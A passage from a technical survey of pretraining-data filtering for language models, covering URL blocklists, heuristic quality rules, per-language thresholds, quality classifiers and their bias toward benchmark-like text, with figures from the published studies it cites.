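Address filters run first because they need only the page's web address. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues started from a public list of about 4.6 million addresses originally intended for universities. About 4.5 million were adult sites, and the rest included phishing, gambling and file-hosting sites.

When the researchers tried the list on 832 million pages, it matched 6.04 million, or 0.73%. They checked by hand every address with more than 4,000 matches and found some harmless ones, including blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites. Fewer than a hundred sites were listed by mistake, but they had so many pages that they accounted for a significant part of what the list removed.

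The team also scored web addresses by the words in them, using three levels of severity. The most explicit terms led to a ban even when they appeared inside a longer string, because some sites break up such words to avoid filters. Other terms had to appear as whole words, and milder ones counted only if at least two appeared. The researchers kept ambiguous fragments, such as one found in "Massachusetts", off the strictest list.

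RefinedWeb's address filter also blocked Wikipedia, arXiv, GitHub and Stack Overflow. The researchers expected others to combine the corpus with separate collections of this material and wanted to avoid duplicates. RefinedWeb alone therefore lacks some of the web's largest sources of technical text.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) describes how C4's builders removed every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene terms. Because the rule ignored context, it also removed medical and legal pages, as well as inoffensive writing associated with minority groups. DeepMind's researchers avoided word lists for that reason and relied on Google's SafeSearch filter. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues judged pages only by their web addresses. A gentler option is to record the number of matches so that a later step can weigh it against other evidence. The *Beam Model Technical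 Report* lists a count of blocked terms among its quality signals, with a separate word list for each language.

### How much the rules remove

Ettinger and colleagues published how much each step of the Olmo 3 filtering removed and how much computing time it took. The third column is calculated from their figures.

| Step, in order | Share of the whole pool removed | Share removed of the pages that reached the step | Share of computing time |
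|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 0.9% | 1% | 1.7% |
| Length | 40.4% | 41% | 8.0% |
| Symbols and letters | 22.1% | 38% | 4.1% |
| Repetition within the page | 12.5% | 34% | 31.4% |
| Line edits | 2.8% | 12% | 10.0% |
| English filter | 2.4% | 11% | 14.3% |
| MADLAD-400 sentence rules | 3.7% | 19% | 5.9% |
| Quality classifiers (scoring only) | 0% | 0% | 24.6% |

The first four steps removed 76% of the pool, and the English filter removed about 2.5% more. The length and symbol rules removed 62.5% of the pool in about 12% of the computing time. The quality classifiers took a quarter of the time, even though they ran only on the remaining pages.

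Each figure depends on the order of the steps, because a page that breaks several rules is counted only under the first one applied. The English filter is the clearest example. RefinedWeb checked language before applying the Gopher rules, and only 48% of the original documents remained after that check. Ettinger and colleagues ran theirs near the end, when fewer pages remained to process. By then the earlier rules, which assume English text, had probably removed most pages in other languages.

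Testing each filter separately avoids this problem. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied filters from the DCLM pipeline to a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. They counted tokens, whereas the figures in the Olmo 3 table are for documents.

| Filter applied to the sample | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| English filter alone | 28.2% |
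| Repetition filter alone | 45.3% |
| Stop-word filter alone | 50.4% |
| Full set of rules modelled on RefinedWeb | 13% |

The rules often remove the same pages. If the first three filters acted independently, only 6.4% of the tokens would survive all three (0.282 × 0.453 × 0.504), yet 13% survived the full set, which includes those three and others. The stop-word filter is also a weak test of language, since at least 22% of the tokens were on pages that passed it but failed the English filter.

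Far fewer pages fail Gopher's rules when the pool is already mostly English than in an unfiltered crawl. Lucy and colleagues applied the rules to one page from each of 10.3 million websites, after keeping only pages that fastText classified as likely to be English. About 28% of the pages failed at least one rule. The length rule was failed most often, by 20.1% of pages, followed by the repetition rules (13.4%), the stop-word rule (9.7%), the letter rule (3.5%), the ellipsis rule (1.1%), the mean word length rule (0.9%), the symbol rule (0.14%) and the bullet rule (0.04%).

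### Why builders use rules, and what the rules miss

Rules are cheap enough to run on every page. The Olmo 3 steps in the table above took about 1,030 machine-hours and cost roughly $11,300, or about a dollar for every 22 million pages. Anyone can also work out which limit a page broke and change that limit. DeepMind's researchers and the RefinedWeb team preferred rules because they don't require a reference set. Both teams worried that a classifier trained on approved text would filter out dialects and the writing of minorities.

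Simple filtering rules also help small models. DeepMind's researchers trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 5 gigabytes of text from successive stages of their pipeline. Models trained on text filtered by the simple rules had a much lower loss on other texts than those trained on raw text, though Mohri and colleagues dispute whether filtering still helps with far more compute.

The rules cannot measure meaning. A page that gives the wrong dose of a medicine has the same counts as one that gives the right dose. Shuffling the words within each line of a good article leaves its length, word lengths, and share of letters and stop words unchanged. It would also hardly affect the language check, because the runs of letters inside the words stay the same. The Gopher rules targeted automatically generated pages, which in 2021 were often lists of keywords, but text from a current language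 model has normal sentences and counts.

Li and colleagues write that rules cannot reliably find faults such as incoherent narratives, illogical arguments and incomplete passages. After applying their rules to the CuraWeb data, they used a trained model to score each remaining page for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and removed pages that fell short on any of the four. This removed 11 billion of the 34.2 billion pages that had passed the rules. Some of the removed pages had passed only because the team had loosened the usual limits, so stricter rules would have left the model fewer pages to remove.

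## Separate rules for technical text and for other languages

Builders chose the usual limits on length, letters and symbols with general English pages in mind. To train Beam, Reflection's researchers selected web pages on mathematics, code and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). The *Beam Model Technical Report* states that Gopher's standard rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each of these three groups, or about 1.8 trillion tokens in total. That is 13% of the distinct text in Beam's training mixture.

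These pages had already passed Reflection's own tests, so the figure does not apply to technical pages in general, many of which are junk. The figure is also higher because Reflection's parser keeps formulas and code, which count against a page.

### Loosening the old rules

Li and colleagues started with the conventional rules for CuraWeb. They tested each rule on a sample of pages, using a model's labels and manual checks to see how many pages it removed correctly. They then dropped five rules and loosened three.

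| What the rule measures | Conventional rule removes a page at | CuraWeb removes a page at |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 50 or fewer | 25 or fewer |
| Hash signs and ellipses per word | More than 0.1 | More than 0.38 |
| Share of letters | Less than 0.8 | Less than 0.26 |
| Median word length | 3 characters or less | No rule |
| Required words | 2 or fewer | No rule |
| Length of the processed text | 10,000 or more | No rule |
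| Lines that start with a bullet point | 90% or more | No rule |
| Lines that end in an ellipsis | 30% or more | No rule |

The limits on repetition and mean word length stayed the same, as did the cap of 100,000 words and the requirement of at least two stop words. In the sample, about 90% of the pages the new rules removed were bad, and the rules kept 90–95% of the good pages.

The lecture notes that failed the old letter rule at 76% would now pass easily. If CuraWeb's version counts words, as Gopher's does, even a page made entirely of formulas like "f(x) = 3x + 2" would pass, because two of the five words contain a letter. Li and colleagues also loosened the symbol rule to protect formulas, but that change probably helps code more, because Python programmers mark comments with hash signs, which formulas seldom contain.

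Pages on mathematics, STEM and code also skip the rules and go straight to the model that scores writing and coherence. That model also assigns the subject labels. It has 300 million parameters and was trained on 500,000 pages labelled by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Because of this exemption, the looser limits can help only ordinary pages and any technical pages that the model failed to recognise.

The new rules kept 34.2 billion pages (87.3%), while the conventional rules would have kept 12.7 billion (32.6%). At least about 14 billion of the 21.5 billion extra pages were not technical, since pages labelled as code, mathematics or STEM made up at most about 22% of the pages kept, or 7.6 billion. The conventional rules were also stricter than Gopher's. They included the length limit of 10,000, probably in characters, which would be about 1,700 English words, far below Gopher's cap of 100,000 words.

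Models with three billion parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens of CuraWeb, averaged 48.1% on ten benchmarks, compared with 46.3% for models trained on DCLM. On a set of school mathematics problems, the CuraWeb models scored 8.2% and the DCLM models 3.7%. But the two corpora differ in much more than their rules. CuraWeb's last two steps, a cut-off for informative content and a sampler that favours it, raised the share of STEM pages from 19.5% to 33.6%. No published comparison isolates the effect of changing the limits.

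### Sorting the pages first

Reflection's team went further and wrote separate rules for each kind of text, so it had to sort the pages before applying any rules. After the team removed exact copies, 97 billion pages remained, too many for a large model to read, so it trained three small classifiers to score each page for mathematics, code and STEM. The team improved the classifiers by further training them on pages where they disagreed with a judge model, a language model that rates text according to a written prompt.

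The team then checked each page's mathematics, code and STEM scores, in that order, and put the page in the first group whose threshold it passed. A tutorial on numerical methods with plenty of both formulas and code would therefore count as mathematics. The fastText language classifier divided the remaining pages into English and non-English. The team removed near-copies within each group before looking for rules.

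### Scoring a rule

To find out which rules suit a group, the researchers drew a random sample of several thousand of its pages. A judge model scored each page from 0 to 4, following a prompt written by hand for that group. The team could then work out the efficiency of any filter:

efficiency = (*q_keep* − *q_all*) / *r*

Here *q_keep* is the mean score of the text the filter keeps, *q_all* is the mean score of all text before filtering, and *r* is the share of tokens the filter removes. Both means are weighted by tokens, so a long page counts for more than a short one.

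Suppose a sample has a mean score of 1.5, and a rule removes 20% of its tokens, which have a mean score of 0.5. The other 80% must then average 1.75, since 0.8 × 1.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.5. Removing 0.2 of the tokens has raised the mean by 0.25, so the rule's efficiency is 0.25 / 0.2 = 1.25.

Efficiency simplifies to the mean score of the text a rule keeps minus the mean score of the text it removes. If *q_out* is the mean score of the removed text, then *q_all* = (1 − *r*) · *q_keep* + *r* · *q_out*. Subtracting this from *q_keep* leaves *r* · (*q_keep* − *q_out*), and dividing by *r* leaves *q_keep* − *q_out*. In the example, efficiency is 1.75 − 0.5 = 1.25. Removing pages at random gives an expected efficiency of zero.

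The gap can also be negative, which is how the method detects a rule applied to the wrong kind of text. Suppose that on general English pages the letter rule removes text averaging 0.4 and keeps text averaging 1.6, an efficiency of 1.2. On mathematics pages the same rule might remove text averaging 2.3, because many of the best pages are full of formulas, and keep text averaging 1.9. Its efficiency there would be −0.4, so dropping the rule would improve the mathematics group.

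Because *r* cancels out, a rule's efficiency does not depend on how much text it removes. A rule that removes one very bad page can score as high as a rule that removes a tenth of the corpus. The team therefore also plotted the mean score of the remaining text against the share of tokens removed so far. Removing pages in order of the judge's scores, worst first, gives the best possible curve, and the team could see how close a set of rules that take little compute came to it.

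### Searching for rules

Reflection had about forty measurements for each page to build rules from, including its word count, its share of curly brackets and the share of its words that are distinct. The search for each group began with basic limits on page length and mean word length, and then repeated four steps:

1. List candidate rules with one or two conditions and calculate the efficiency of each on the pages still in the sample.
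2. Read the pages that the leading candidates would remove and keep, then choose a rule.
3. Apply the rule and take the matching pages out of the sample.
4. Start again, and stop when the remaining candidates gain too little for the text they cost.

Candidate cut-offs come from the group's own pages, at regular steps through the distribution of each measurement. The cut-offs tried for the share of words without letters would therefore be higher for mathematics pages than for general English. Rules with two conditions can separate pages that a single count cannot. For example, a page with many curly brackets may be a useful program or the remains of a broken template, and a second condition on repeated words might tell them apart.

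Recalculating after each rule matters because a rule that looks excellent at first, such as a limit on repeated lines, may look nearly useless once another rule has removed the same pages.

Reading the pages in the second step also guards against choosing a rule that scored well by chance. With forty measurements and twenty cut-offs each, there would be 800 rules with one condition and more than 300,000 with two, and some of them would do so on a sample of a few thousand pages. After reading the pages, the researchers sometimes moved a cut-off or chose a lower-ranked rule over the top one.

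### What happened to mathematics

The team published the number of tokens left in each group after every step. The figures are in trillions, and the shares in the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Group | After sorting | After removing near-copies | After rules | After quality classifiers | Share at the start | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.862 | 0.552 | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
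| Code | 2.422 | 1.167 | 0.958 | 0.458 | 2.2% | 4.7% |
| STEM | 6.913 | 3.992 | 3.376 | 2.291 | 6.2% | 23.5% |
| English | 100.815 | 46.956 | 14.868 | 6.691 | 90.8% | 68.7% |
| All four | 111.012 | 52.666 | 19.504 | 9.743 | 100% | 100% |

Mathematics lost almost two thirds of its text, but its share of the total quadrupled because it kept 35.2% of its tokens while the four groups together kept 8.8%. The share rose at every step, from 0.78% to 1.0%, 1.6% and finally 3.1%. The last increase came from the team's quality classifiers, which halved the total but were not used on mathematics pages.

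Some separate rules were still strict. The rules for mathematics removed 45% of the tokens that reached them, compared with losses of 15% in STEM, 18% in code and 68% in English.

The three technical groups together grew from 9% of the tokens to 31%. If the standard rules had then removed 80–88% of that technical text and none of the English text, the technical share would have fallen to 5–8%, below the original 9%. The rules would probably have removed some English text too, so the share would have been somewhat higher than that.

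### Limits for each language

Limits set for English fail in other languages partly because words differ in length, and because some scripts, such as Chinese and Thai, do not separate words with spaces. The *FineWeb2* pipeline sets separate limits for each of more than a thousand languages. This requires a program that divides each language's text into words. Where none exists, the pipeline uses one from a closely related language, such as the Italian program for Sicilian pages.

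The builders made each language's stop-word list by counting how often each word appears in a reference text, usually the language's Wikipedia, and keeping every word above a set frequency. A fixed number of words would suit some languages badly. German, for example, uses "der", "die" and "das" where English uses only "the". The builders also had to remove entries that contained no letters, and English words that got in because some Wikipedias contained a lot of English. As in Gopher's rules, a page must contain at least two words from its language's list.

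The builders tried five ways of converting an English limit for use in another language. In an invented example, the mean word length on English pages averages 5 characters, with a standard deviation of 2, and the limit is 10. German pages average 6 characters, with a standard deviation of 2.2. The median equals the average in both languages.

| Method | How it sets the German limit | German limit |
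|---|---|---|
| Copy | Use the English limit | 10 |
| Distance from the mean | The English limit is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so go as far above the German mean | 11.5 |
| Ratio of medians | Multiply the English limit by 6/5 | 12 |
| Same share | Remove the same fraction of German pages as the limit removes in English | Depends on the pages |
| Fixed tail | Remove exactly 10% of German pages | Depends on the pages |

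To compare the methods, the builders trained 207 models with 1.46 billion parameters, each on 29 billion tokens of a single language. The nine test languages were Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. The fixed-tail method had the best average rank for FineWeb's rules on punctuation and short lines, the same-share method for Gopher's rules on words and symbols, and the distance-from-the-mean method for the repetition rules. The limits came from Wikipedia for the first two and from crawled text for the third. This pattern has no obvious explanation and may mean that the methods differ little.

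The builders also replaced the single cut-off for language identification with one for each language, set one standard deviation below that language's median confidence score but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. This gave 0.88 for Arabic and 0.3 for Swahili, where even the low cut-off removed 64% of the pages. For seven of the nine languages, the formula's cut-off fell within or at the edge of the range that had produced the best models. Those ranges depend on single runs and sometimes on tiny differences. For example, four cut-offs for Thai gave scores of 6.8%, 6.2%, 6.8% and 6.9%. The evidence is stronger for Swahili, where the score rose from 8.8% with no cut-off to 10.9% at 0.3.

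In longer runs of 350 billion tokens, the adapted rules improved the models in all nine languages. The builders then compared the finished corpus, FineWeb2, with other public datasets in those nine languages and five more that they had not used in the design. Models trained on FineWeb2 did better than those trained on earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of the 14 languages. In some languages, though, a dataset designed by experts in that language was better than FineWeb2.

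An Arabic experiment was less encouraging. In *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025) applied a version of FineWeb's pipeline to Arabic pages and trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 25 billion tokens from each stage. Average accuracy on ten Arabic benchmarks was 33.6% for raw text, 34.0% after C4's rules, 33.7% after the Gopher and FineWeb rules, and 34.0% after the removal of near-copies. These rules made little or no detectable difference, since the averages had standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.35 points when the team trained three models on each of several finished datasets. The Arabic part of FineWeb2 scored 33.5% in the same setup, no better than the raw text. The models may be too small to benefit from cleaner data, but limits tuned to Arabic did not detectably outperform borrowed ones.

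### Errors in sorting

Separate rules work only if pages are sorted into the right groups, and sorting is hardest for the rarest groups. Reflection's English group had 117 times as many tokens as its mathematics group. If the mathematics classifier had wrongly accepted 0.5% of the English text, it would have let in 0.5 trillion tokens, more than half of what the mathematics group contained. The team therefore aimed for high precision, meaning that few of the pages in a group should be there by mistake. As a result, the classifiers miss some technical pages, which then go through the English rules. In CuraWeb, a page mislabelled as technical skips the rules, and only the scoring model can remove it.

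Rare languages have the same problem. When a language with little text online closely resembles a widely used one, pages in the larger language can make up more than 90% of those the classifier assigns to the smaller one. To find such errors, FineWeb2 used lists of words that are common in one language and rare in others. In about a third of some 1,900 languages, more than 10% of the pages contained none of the listed words. FineWeb2 removed those pages unless the web address pointed to the language, for example by including its name. A manual check of three of the smaller languages found that precision had improved by almost 30% for some. The remaining text often comes from a narrow range of sources. In 70% of the 1,868 combinations of language and script in FineWeb2, more than half of the pages come from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia.

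### Errors in judging

Reflection's method also depends on how its judge scores quality. The scoring resembles that of FineWeb-Edu, an English corpus whose judge rated pages for educational value. If such a judge scores polished lessons above terse proofs, the search will find rules that remove terse proofs, and the average score of the remaining text will go up. The mistake won't show up in the scores because the same judge produced them.

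People do not fully agree on quality either. In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) asked 15 trained annotators to rate the educational value of 511 English web pages from 0 to 5, with three ratings per page. At least two of the three ratings matched for 78.5% of the pages, compared with about 44% if the annotators had picked scores at random. The researchers examined the pages with the widest disagreement and concluded that their value was a matter of opinion.

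The language of the prompt also affects the scores. AlOtaibi and colleagues had one model score the same 10,000 Arabic pages twice, once with FineWeb-Edu's English prompt and once with an Arabic translation. The model gave lower scores with the Arabic prompt, so a fixed cut-off would keep fewer pages with that prompt.

Testing whether a judge's preferences help requires training models. Neither Reflection nor Li and colleagues published a comparison of otherwise identical models trained with and without separate rules for technical text. For languages, Ali and colleagues did publish a comparison. They trained small scorers to imitate three large judge models, used them to select pages from FineWeb2's unfiltered text, and then trained two-billion-parameter models in 13 languages from the main European families. The scorers kept more text than FineWeb2's rules did, and the models trained on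 their selections were better, so even a judge with debatable preferences can improve on limits set language by language.

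## Scoring pages with a trained quality classifier

The scorers that Ali and colleagues built for European languages are quality classifiers, and most builders of large corpora now run one after the heuristic filters. A quality classifier lets them define good text by example instead of by rule. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual steps:

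1. Choose a reference set, a small collection of texts to treat as good.
2. Draw an equal number of pages at random from the pool.
3. Turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart.
4. Score every page in the pool from 0 to 1, where the score estimates the chance that the page came from the reference set.
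5. Keep the top-scoring fraction.

The contrast group is a random sample of the pool, not a set of pages labeled as bad. It includes good pages too, which affects what the score means.

### Choosing the reference set

OpenAI used this kind of classifier in 2020 to filter Common Crawl for GPT-3, with sources such as Wikipedia and books as its reference set. It kept each page with a probability that rose with the page's score, so a few low-scoring pages remained. Meta later filtered Common Crawl for its first LLaMA models, using Wikipedia as the reference set.

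*DataComp-LM* tested whether such edited prose is the best reference text. The researchers trained fastText, the classifier many pipelines use to identify languages, on about 400,000 texts, half of them reference texts and half random pages that had already passed rules like RefinedWeb's. For each reference set, they kept the top-scoring 10% of pages and trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens. Each model's combined score covers 22 tasks, rescaled so that 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect result.

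| Reference set | Combined score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, and simple explanations | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| Wikipedia, web text and books, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia alone | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages | 34.7 | 25.0% |

The winning set combined OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic training examples for chat assistants, with popular posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Its 3.5-point lead on the combined score is much larger than the run-to-run variation other researchers have measured with DCLM's pipeline. The MMLU scores are less informative because guessing gives 25%. The researchers also found that selecting instruction-like text did not reduce the gains from later instruction training.

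In smaller runs, fastText scored 30.2, compared with 27.5 for the rules alone. Asking a language model directly whether each page was useful scored 28.6, and a classifier on neural embeddings scored 27.2. Later experiments with better embeddings or labels have instead favoured neural classifiers.

For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues trained their classifier on ratings instead of a collected reference set. They had Meta's Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 FineWeb pages for educational value, from 0 to 5, and trained a small model to predict the rating. They could then score all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb with the small model, which would have been far too expensive with the large one. The small model reads at most 512 tokens, and the example code on Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier* page cuts off anything longer, so a long page's score depends only on its opening.

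FineWeb-Edu consists of the pages that scored at least 3, which total 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another corpus built from FineWeb, reports that a cut-off of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did much better on MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA (a set of elementary science questions) than models trained on FineWeb.

Comparisons of DCLM and FineWeb-Edu disagree. When DCLM's researchers trained seven-billion-parameter models on about 280 billion tokens of each corpus, the DCLM model scored 50.8% on MMLU and the FineWeb-Edu model scored 37.3%. In a later test with one-billion-parameter models, FineWeb-Edu scored higher on MMLU, 34.7% to 31.6%. The corpora also differ in their extractors, rules and crawls, so neither result isolates the effect of the classifier.

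Developers can choose a reference set by experiment. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a paper on a family of small models, describes adding each candidate collection to the last steps of training a nearly finished model and measuring the improvement. According to the paper, this takes much less compute than training a new model from scratch for every candidate.

### Classifiers for other languages

Ali and colleagues followed the FineWeb-Edu approach. They translated their 511 human-rated pages into 35 European languages and compared large models as judges by how closely each model's ranking of the pages matched the human ranking. The best three came from the Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The small scorers that imitate these judges all share one multilingual embedding model. The scorers themselves account for less than 1% of the parameters, so adding one for another purpose, such as judging code,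 adds little computation.

The three scorers ranked pages very similarly, with correlations above 0.87, but Gemma's gave higher scores than Mistral's, and Mistral's higher than Llama's. A fixed cut-off of 3 would therefore keep different amounts of text depending on the scorer, so the researchers set the cut-off by percentile and required all three to agree.

| Cut-off for each scorer | Tokens kept, compared with FineWeb2's rules | Average benchmark result, compared with FineWeb2's rules |
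|---|---|---|
| 60th percentile | 4.8% more | 4.3% higher |
| 70th percentile | 15.8% fewer | 6.7% higher |

The benchmark figures are relative changes in the probability the models assigned to correct answers. The scorers also improved on FineWeb2's rules in Arabic, Thai and Chinese, none of which appeared in their training data.

Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, adapted DCLM's approach and trained a separate classifier for each language. Their reference sets combined instructions and answers with exam questions, including questions from MMLU itself. They kept the top 10% of FineWeb2's pages in Chinese, German and French, but 56% in Arabic and 65% in Danish, which have less text available. They then trained one-billion-parameter models on up to 119 billion tokens.

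A model trained on the filtered text matched the MMLU score of the FineWeb2 baseline with as little as 15% of the training tokens. The 15% refers to tokens used in training, not the share of pages kept. For the languages with the most text, training on about 20 billion filtered tokens matched training on 119 billion baseline tokens. Gains were smaller in Arabic and Danish, where the filter removed less.

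Using one collection of exam questions alone as the reference set produced worse models than using no classifier. The German part of that collection consists mostly of driving-licence questions. Combining all the collections gave the best results. A small neural network using multilingual embeddings did better than fastText, the reverse of DCLM's finding.

### Rating clusters instead of pages

A classifier has to generalise from a few hundred thousand ratings to billions of pages. *TBDFiltering* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) avoids training one by grouping similar pages and rating a sample from each group. The method divides long pages into chunks, embeds the chunks and builds a tree in which large clusters split into smaller ones. Starting at the top of the tree, it has a large model rate 100 random chunks from a cluster. It keeps the whole cluster if the average rating is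 high enough and discards it if the average is low enough. Otherwise it repeats the test on the smaller clusters inside.

Suppose the limits are 1 and 3 on a scale of 0 to 5, and a cluster of gardening pages averages 2.1. Because 2.1 falls between the limits, the method splits the cluster into plant-care guides, which average 3.4, and seed-shop listings, which average 0.6. It keeps the guides and drops the listings. This takes 300 ratings, whether the cluster holds ten thousand chunks or ten million.

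If the process ends with *K* clusters, it needs at most 2 × *K* × 100 ratings. The paper also proves a loose bound on the error. For 1,000 final clusters at 95% confidence, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average quality of the kept or discarded text could miss its threshold by up to about 0.32. In one of the two experimental settings, the thresholds were only 0.1 apart, at 0.1 and 0.2. The researchers used a less conservative interval in practice, so the evidence that the method works is mainly experimental.

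They trained models with 270 million, one billion and four billion parameters on 172 billion tokens. Compared with a random sample, filtering raised average results on eight benchmarks by a relative 1–5%. It beat the FineWeb-Edu classifier at the two smaller sizes and matched it at the largest, though the researchers call this comparison inconclusive because the two methods used ratings from different large models.

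The method rated fewer than 10% of the chunks, which is much less work than rating all of them but may not be less than training a classifier. Ten percent of C4's 394 million chunks would be 39 million ratings, while FineWeb-Edu's classifier needed 460,000.

### What the score measures

It is natural to read a classifier's score as similarity to the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues show that this is not quite right. Let *p_HQ(x)* be the probability of drawing page *x* from the reference set, and *p_LQ(x)* the probability of drawing it from the pool (HQ and LQ stand for high and low quality). The classifier trains on equal numbers of texts from each, so by Bayes' rule the chance that page *x* came from the reference set is:

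*s(x)* = *p_HQ(x)* / (*p_HQ(x)* + *p_LQ(x)*)

Dividing the top and bottom by *p_LQ(x)* gives *s* = *r* / (*r* + 1), where *r* = *p_HQ(x)* / *p_LQ(x)*. Since *s* rises with *r*, ranking pages by score gives the same order as ranking them by this ratio.

| Page | *p_HQ* | *p_LQ* | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.005 | 0.001 | 5 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3 | 0.75 |

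Page B ranks above page A, even though A is four times as typical of the reference set, because B is rare in the pool and A is common. The score therefore depends on the pool as much as on the reference set, so the same page would get a different score in a different crawl. The derivation assumes an ideal classifier, and a real one only approximates this ranking because its input is just an embedding or word counts.

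Filtering removes the pages below the cut-off and leaves the rest in the proportions they had in the pool, so the filtered corpus does not match the proportions of the reference set. For example, a cut-off at a ratio of 2 keeps pages B and C. C is ten times as common as B in the pool (0.01 against 0.001) and in the filtered corpus, but only six times as common in the reference set (0.03 against 0.005).

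### Better benchmarks, worse predictions

If filtering made the corpus more like the reference set, models trained on it should predict the reference set better. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on selections from RedPajama-V2, a large web corpus. They tried several reference sets and kept progressively smaller fractions of the corpus. Accuracy on the easy ARC questions generally rose as the filter became stricter, but with a reference set of mathematical web pages, the strictest filter lowered accuracy, probably because it selected pages too specialised to help.

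As the fraction kept shrank, loss on the reference set fell at first and then rose, for every reference set except the ARC questions themselves. With two reference sets, the strictest filters produced models that had higher loss on the reference set than a model trained on the unfiltered pool, even though they answered more ARC questions correctly.

The researchers attribute the rise in loss under strict filtering to reference texts that resemble ordinary pool pages. These texts have low ratios, so a strict filter discards pages like them. To test this, the team sorted one reference set, KnowledgePile, into ten groups by score. As the filter became stricter, loss kept falling on the top-scoring group and rose sharply on the bottom group. Averaging the groups gives the fall and rise in loss seen for the whole set.

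The top groups were also closer to the ARC questions in embedding space. Training a 1.3-billion-parameter model further on the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved its ARC score, while training it on the same number of tokens from the whole set did not. In effect, the classifier filters the reference set along with the pool. The researchers suggest this helps because reference texts that resemble the pool share more of its noise.

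A comparison with importance sampling supports this account. That method groups the pool into clusters and samples from them to match the reference set as closely as possible. It gave a lower loss on the reference set than the classifier did, but the classifier gave better benchmark results when the reference set was OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers. Importance sampling gave better benchmark results only when the reference set was the benchmark itself.

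The researchers also argue that filtering can be better than having more reference text. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the pool, used that selection as a new, much larger reference set, and then kept the top 1% by the new scores. A model trained on the 1% scored 53.8%, and one trained on the larger set scored 50.1%. However, the larger set was a loosely filtered crawl, so this result may show only that strict filtering beats loose filtering. It doesn't show that a filtered crawl would beat an equally large collection of carefully chosen text.

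The researchers propose a stricter test of quality, called data-conditioning. One corpus is better than another if a model trained on the first predicts the second at least as well as a model trained on the second. Text with fewer scrambled pages mostly passed this test against text with more of them, but higher classifier scores did not produce the same ordering. They conclude that the scores reflect style and subject more than general quality.

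### Overlap with the benchmarks

Quality classifiers tend to favor text that resembles benchmark questions. DCLM's reference set consists of answers and explanations, FineWeb-Edu's judge gives higher scores to teaching material, and many benchmarks are school or university exams. Nait Saada and colleagues found that text selected with the usual reference sets gets closer to benchmark questions in embedding space as the filter becomes stricter.

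The pattern appears in a comparison of English corpora by Messmer and colleagues, who trained a one-billion-parameter model on 119 billion tokens from each. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects, and TriviaQA consists of quiz questions without answer choices.

| Benchmark | FineWeb, no classifier | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | Messmer and colleagues' selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, easy set | 58.8% | 69.7% | 64.7% | 66.7% |
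| MMLU | 30.3% | 34.7% | 31.6% | 34.0% |
| HellaSwag | 59.3% | 57.0% | 59.6% | 60.4% |
| PIQA | 76.2% | 74.1% | 75.1% | 75.1% |
| TriviaQA | 3.7% | 3.2% | 12.4% | 8.2% |

Selecting for educational value raised the ARC score by almost 11 points but lowered the scores on both common-sense tests and on the quiz. Busa-Fekete and colleagues found something similar when they applied the FineWeb-Edu classifier to The Pile, C4 and FineWeb. The classifier raised ARC results by 11% in relative terms, while its average effect on each of the other seven benchmarks was between −0.6% and +1.1%.

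Another possible cause is leakage, since a classifier that favours exam-like pages may let in pages that contain the test questions. DCLM's researchers removed matching MMLU questions and answers from their corpus, and the MMLU score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%. Messmer and colleagues, who had put MMLU questions in their reference set, removed every document that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark. This removed 0.19% of documents from the filtered text and 0.16% from ordinary FineWeb. The filtered text's lead over FineWeb on MMLU fell from 3.7 points to 1.7, while its lead on the easy ARC set hardly changed.

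Leakage therefore explains part of the gain in some cases, but the main cause seems to be that the selected pages resemble the tests in subject and style. This is useful if users will ask exam-like questions, but benchmark gains overstate the improvement for other uses. Selecting for educational value also shifts the corpus towards some topics and removes much of its code.

### Rewriting pages to raise their scores

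If a score measures educational value, presenting the same information differently should not change the score much. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a large language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation. They then scored both versions with three classifiers, two of them from NVIDIA. One of these two, NemoCurator Mixtral, was trained on the same pages as the FineWeb-Edu classifier but with ratings from a different large model, according to NVIDIA's *fineweb edu* documentation.

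| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Newly passed a cut-off of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column gives the share that originally scored 2 or lower but passed after rewriting. For FineWeb-Edu, the body of the paper gives 6% and the abstract about 7%. Either figure is large compared with the roughly 9% of FineWeb's tokens that normally pass. Average scores rose in all 26 topics the researchers examined.

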